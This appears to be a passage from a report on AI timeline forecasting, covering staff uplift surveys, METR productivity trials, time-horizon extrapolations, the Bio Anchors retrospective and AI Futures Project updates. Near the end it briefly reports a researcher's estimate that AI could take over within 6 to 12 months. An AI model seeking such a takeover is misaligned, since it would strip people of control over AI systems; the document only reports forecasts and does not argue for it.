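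If the polls were right about the trend, Anthropic's progress should have accelerated noticeably during 2026. In Cotra's model, research input grows with the square root of labour, so a rise in labour from 4 to 12 times its old level would take algorithmic progress from 2 to about 3.5 times its old pace. If algorithms supply half of the total growth, overall progress would go from 1.5 to about 2.2 times the old pace. Some of this acceleration would appear only later, since a model that finished training in September benefited from work done months before. The prediction will be easier to test once Anthropic has trained more models.

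METR had already criticised an Anthropic survey in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had used the survey, which covered how staff used Claude Opus 4.6, to argue that its models were not close to automating research. METR found that it provided little evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, and recommended larger samples and more finely graded answers. The same weaknesses make it hard to trust polls that now support the opposite conclusion.

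### What the productivity trials found

A randomised trial can check such reports, and METR ran one in early 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the study's abstract. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, which then mostly meant the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

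| | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The developers thought AI had cut their working time by 20%, when it had actually increased that time by 19%. They therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19/0.80). They made this estimate after doing the work, so experience with the tools had barely corrected their forecasts.

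The trial doesn't show how useful AI is now, because the tools were far weaker and the developers knew their projects so well that they had less to gain than most people. But the size of the error in their estimates still applies. Dividing Anthropic's 12 by 1.5 gives 8, which is still a very large uplift. The error could easily be larger at Anthropic, though. The developers in the trial still did half of their work without AI, so they had something to compare with. Someone who has used agents every day for a year has to imagine how long the work would take by hand. They might also count work they would never have bothered to do without AI, which increases the amount they produce by more than its value.

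METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, paid $50 an hour. As in the first trial, developers described each task in advance and METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI. Wider use of AI soon made this design harder to apply. People who rely on agents may not want to join a study that requires them to do some work by hand, or may withhold the tasks where AI would help most. The trial would then miss the largest gains and understate the benefit. Agents can also work on several tasks at once, so the time a developer records for one task no longer measures the labour it took. These problems have weakened the most reliable method for checking self-reports at the time when the reported gains are largest.

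### Counting code and automated research

Companies also track what their staff and models produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer at the company merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Thomas Kwa of METR argued that the figure is still informative. He found that if each line is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. For a researcher who spends half their time on code, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This result depends heavily on Kwa's condition. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, coding output has risen only fourfold and research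 output has doubled. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa, and he noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had. Even 2.8 is below the fourfold uplift that staff reported in April.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so rating errors could affect the trend as well as the level. The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did 26% of the work without using any human time, and people spread their effort over the other 74%, output would rise by a factor of only about 1.35 (1/0.74). The index leaves out AI's help with work that people still lead, which Anthropic's staff told METR accounts for most of the acceleration. A rising share is therefore a better indicator of how soon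 the company could depend less on its researchers than of how much faster it works today.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The Indian Express notes that the company is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's records suggest that the intern is not very dependable. In October, its agents succeeded on only 35% of shorter internal tasks, which would take a person four to eight hours. The intern milestone also concerns what the system can do at its best, so a company could reach it without any change in its overall pace, for example if checking the intern's results took people as long as producing them would have.

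## How forecasters turn measured rates into dates

To turn a measured rate into a date, a forecaster has to choose a measure, a target value, and a rule for how the rate will change. For example, on METR's time horizon measure, Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. If the target is a task that would take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon has to double about seven times (log₂(2,000/16)).

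At 89 days per doubling, METR's fastest estimate, seven doublings take about 20 months and end in December 2027. At 207 days, the original estimate for 2019 to early 2025, they take almost four years and end in early 2030. The table also includes other targets and a rule under which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Target task | Doublings | 89 days, constant | 89 days, shrinking | 207 days, constant | 207 days, shrinking |
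|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 months | 9 months | 23 months | 20 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 months | 15 months | 47 months | 35 months |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 25 months | 17 months | 58 months | 40 months |

The doubling time affects the forecast date most. At a constant rate, raising the target horizon from one year to three adds only 5 to 11 months, while changing the doubling time from 89 to 207 days delays the one-year horizon by 27 months. Under the rule that doubling times shrink, a first doubling of 89 days makes the horizon infinite after 29 months, so even very large targets are reached by then.

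Stricter standards push the forecast date back because the horizon has to double more times to meet them. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours, so requiring 80% reliability adds two doublings, or 6 to 14 months. He also calculated, for OpenAI, that horizons on real work are 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks. If that gap persisted, it would add five more doublings, or between 15 months and almost three years. He thinks the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

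The choice of rate can make even a forecast for the same year wrong. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes starting her January forecast from the five-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 in case the recent trend was faster. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. At 89 days per doubling, the same starting point gives about 120 hours by the end of the year.

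### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this type is Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which used effective compute as its measure. Cotra estimated in several ways how much training compute a transformative AI would need, for example from the computing capacity of a human brain or from all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history, and took a weighted average of the estimates. The target was around twelve orders of magnitude above the compute used to train GPT-3, which was about 10²³ FLOP.

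The forecast in Cotra's Bio Anchors report centred on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, describes this as about 20 years too late. The retrospective relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the growth rates in Cotra's report and in a later model by Davidson with Epoch AI's data and projections.

| Yearly growth | Assumed | Epoch AI's figure |
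|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 2.8x (implied by the other two) | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

Algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. Cotra had started from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute requirement for image classifiers halved every 16 months, and from a second-hand summary of older work that gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. She then assumed slower progress of 1.3x a year, or a halving every 32 months, because large groups of researchers could optimise directly for those narrow tasks but not for a transformative model. She said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Astral Codex Ten's explanation for the error is that matching AlexNet was an easy target, and the compute needed for harder tasks falls faster.

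Dividing the distance by the growth rate shows how much the date depends on that rate. Twelve orders of magnitude take 22 years at 3.6x a year and 12 years at 10.7x. A tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by only one or two years. Cotra's own model was more complicated, and its central date was later than this division gives. Critics directed much of their attention at the strange biological estimates, though the growth rates deserved more of it.

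Davidson's 2023 model, which added the effect of AI on AI research, had moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox got 2030 using Epoch AI's growth rates. Astral Codex Ten takes this as a sign that the method was sound apart from one or two inputs, which is somewhat generous because 2030 has been checked only against current opinion. The 3.0x estimate of algorithmic progress is also disputed. If compute grows 3.6x a year, an algorithmic rate of 2x would cover the distance in 14 years and 10x in less than 8.

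The uncertainty was also too small. Cotra's model gave less than 10% probability to dates as early as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had pointed out that it used single fixed values for important inputs such as algorithmic efficiency, instead of ranges that could change over time.

### Horizons, uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, defines its targets by what a company would do, rather than by a score. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since August 2026, the group has assumed in its forecasts that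 development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecast dates would be too early if governments or companies deliberately slowed it down.

These forecasts have moved in both directions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while his group was preparing the AI 2027 scenario. The group kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model did, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point.

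AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again in April. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. Both had shortened their estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

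Applying his old settings to Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, at a constant rate, gives 68 months. The shorter doubling time reduces that by about 18 months, and the lower target reduces it by another 6. About three quarters of this change therefore came from measurements, and the rest came from a judgement about what an Automated Coder requires.

Nobody knows which horizon is right for that milestone, or whether any finite value is. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other measures in August, coding uplift and company revenue. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. The simple version of their method assumes that the gain above 1 grows exponentially:

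uplift − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(m/d)

where u₀ is today's uplift, m is the number of months from now and d is the doubling time in months. They subtract 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one value at a time gives very different dates.

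| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift at the target | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | Spring 2030 |

All these values come from AI Futures Project. The 3.5-month figure comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, after a correction for Mythos Preview's unusually high score. The two surveys are not very comparable because the first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo's lower bound, an uplift of roughly 1.04x, comes from a METR study that METR thought understated the benefit.

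One reader of the August update objected that no speed-up of human coders, however large, shows that AI could manage without them. The full model handles this by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do rises towards a ceiling above 100%, so it always passes 100% eventually. If the ceiling were exactly 100%, some important work would always remain for people and the milestone would never arrive. The group finds that unrealistic, but it can't rule this out with its uplift data.

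The group found that the leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and guessed how high it would be when an Automated Coder arrives. Revenue is hard to fake, but it also depends on prices, market share and the amount of compute available to serve customers. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8x in early 2026, and that growth accelerated mainly because fast-growing Anthropic had become a larger part of the total. A company can't take customers from its rivals forever, and the AI Futures Project allows for some of this by assuming that Anthropic's growth slows from 10x a year to between 5x and 7x.

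All three measures gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The measures are not independent, though, because the same few people chose the parameters and the methods share one model of how research and compute develop. The group acknowledges it may have subconsciously favoured parameter values that confirmed its views. Its members tried to choose their values before looking at the results, but Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before he set his.

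### Adjusting by judgement

Expert surveys and forecasting websites ask people for a date directly. Respondents still need to decide what counts as reaching the target and whether progress will speed up. They usually don't have to write those assumptions down, so two people can give the same date for incompatible reasons.

The AI Futures Project also uses judgement to adjust the dates it calculates. In August, its model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, and Brendan Halstead lowered this to 60% to allow for problems the model leaves out. Lifland had made a larger correction to an earlier model's date for a superhuman coder, from December 2028 to 2030, and in August he still thought the later date looked more accurate. By November he expected AI to surpass human researchers in 2027.

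Writing the assumptions down doesn't guarantee agreement either. In the discussion under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader noted that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for TED-AI had not moved closer together even as both dates drew nearer. Lifland replied that the absolute difference had stayed about the same and that he found this somewhat concerning.

### Grading reality against a scenario

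*AI 2027* contains dated predictions about benchmarks, compute, revenue and research uplift, so its authors can compare the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario. At a pace of 75%, three months of progress in the scenario takes four months in reality. They estimated the pace at about 65% in April 2026 and 70% to 90% in August, depending on which metrics they included and how they combined them.

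To turn the grade into a date, AI Futures Project stretches the rest of the scenario by the same factor:

date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25)/pace

The scenario came out in April 2025, or 2025.25, and the formula places its Automated Coder at the start of 2027.

| Pace relative to *AI 2027* | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 |

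The choice of metrics affects the grade considerably. The group's largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion, because the survey it had chosen showed no change. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* records a suggestion to leave that metric out, since public awareness doesn't determine how fast AI improves. Leaving it out would have raised the measured pace. Research uplift scored poorly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. For the August grade, the group also dropped some predictions about 2025 and began to grade public and internal uplift separately, so part of the rise from 65% may come from these changes.

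A larger problem is that the formula measures progress in scenario time, much as other forecasts measure it in years of past progress. For example, a scenario might have 1 unit of progress in its first year, 2 in its second and 4 in its third, while actual progress is 1 unit every year. After two years, actual progress totals 2 units, which the scenario reached in a year and a half, so the formula gives a pace of 75%. Dividing the scenario's three years by 0.75 gives a forecast of four years for all 7 units, but at 1 unit a year they will take seven.

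In this example, the grade would keep falling, to 67% after three years, though nothing about the real world had changed. A pace of 75% gives the right date only if real progress accelerates as it does in the scenario, but later, and that acceleration is what forecasters most need to test.

### Forecasts after November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, led to some large revisions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this finding that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. On that measure, Anthropic was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August the same group had found reality behind the scenario on most measures. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the probability of a speed-up this large by November had been less than 4%.

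They then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in research taste (judgement about which ideas to pursue) | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Rising uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
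| Model runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

For the last method, the forecasters kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The resulting date is probably the least reliable, because it depends on simulations that were very unlikely under the original model. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, which implies slower growth than in most of the remaining simulations, the dates moved later. They have not worked out why the original model was wrong, and they published quickly, with a warning that the calculations might contain errors.

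The forecasters all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had been about the end of 2028, so it moved at least a year earlier. Lifland's moved from about 2030 to 2027, as quoted in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a blog post by thezvi. The post also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace.

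thezvi changed much less, having already expected rapid acceleration. The post puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and says it would be surprising if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that people were updating too quickly, and had become less comfortable with his own earlier endorsement of METR's findings. Naam also held to his criticism of forecasts based on benchmarks.

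### What the disagreement is about

Part of the dispute is about the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI. The AI Futures Project treats this step as more AI research, so faster research brings both dates forward. Tadepalli replies that this is the step sceptics usually doubt. An AI that excels at AI research may still lack data from other fields, and collecting those data could take a long time. METR's report covers only the automation of AI research at Anthropic and provides no evidence about this later step, so someone could accept all its conclusions and still expect TED-AI much later than 2027.

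Forecasters also disagree about whether the acceleration will compound. Cotra argues that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In the spring, Todd thought existing trends would lead to something like human-level general AI in three to four years, or in one to two if progress accelerated. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the case against compounding made by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks models could instead improve at AI research as they did at mathematics, where they went from unreliable four-digit addition in 2023 to results that mathematicians had been unable to reach. The comparison is weaker for research that needs long and expensive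 experiments.

Compounding matters less for the first milestone than for what follows. Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 even if progress only continues at its recent rate. That date depends more on whether research taste and self-reported uplift on well-defined tasks predict performance on real work. Naam's evidence from OpenAI and Google bears directly on that question, but most arguments about an intelligence explosion do not.

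METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but Tadepalli thinks compute for experiments is a likely cause. If he is right, how long the new pace lasts depends partly on how quickly Anthropic can keep adding chips.

A slowdown in compute would also delay the one-year task. In the earlier example, where growth in training compute slows from fivefold to twofold a year, effective compute grows about two thirds as fast. If horizon growth slowed in proportion, each doubling would take about 135 days instead of 89, and the one-year task would arrive after 31 months instead of 20, in late 2028.
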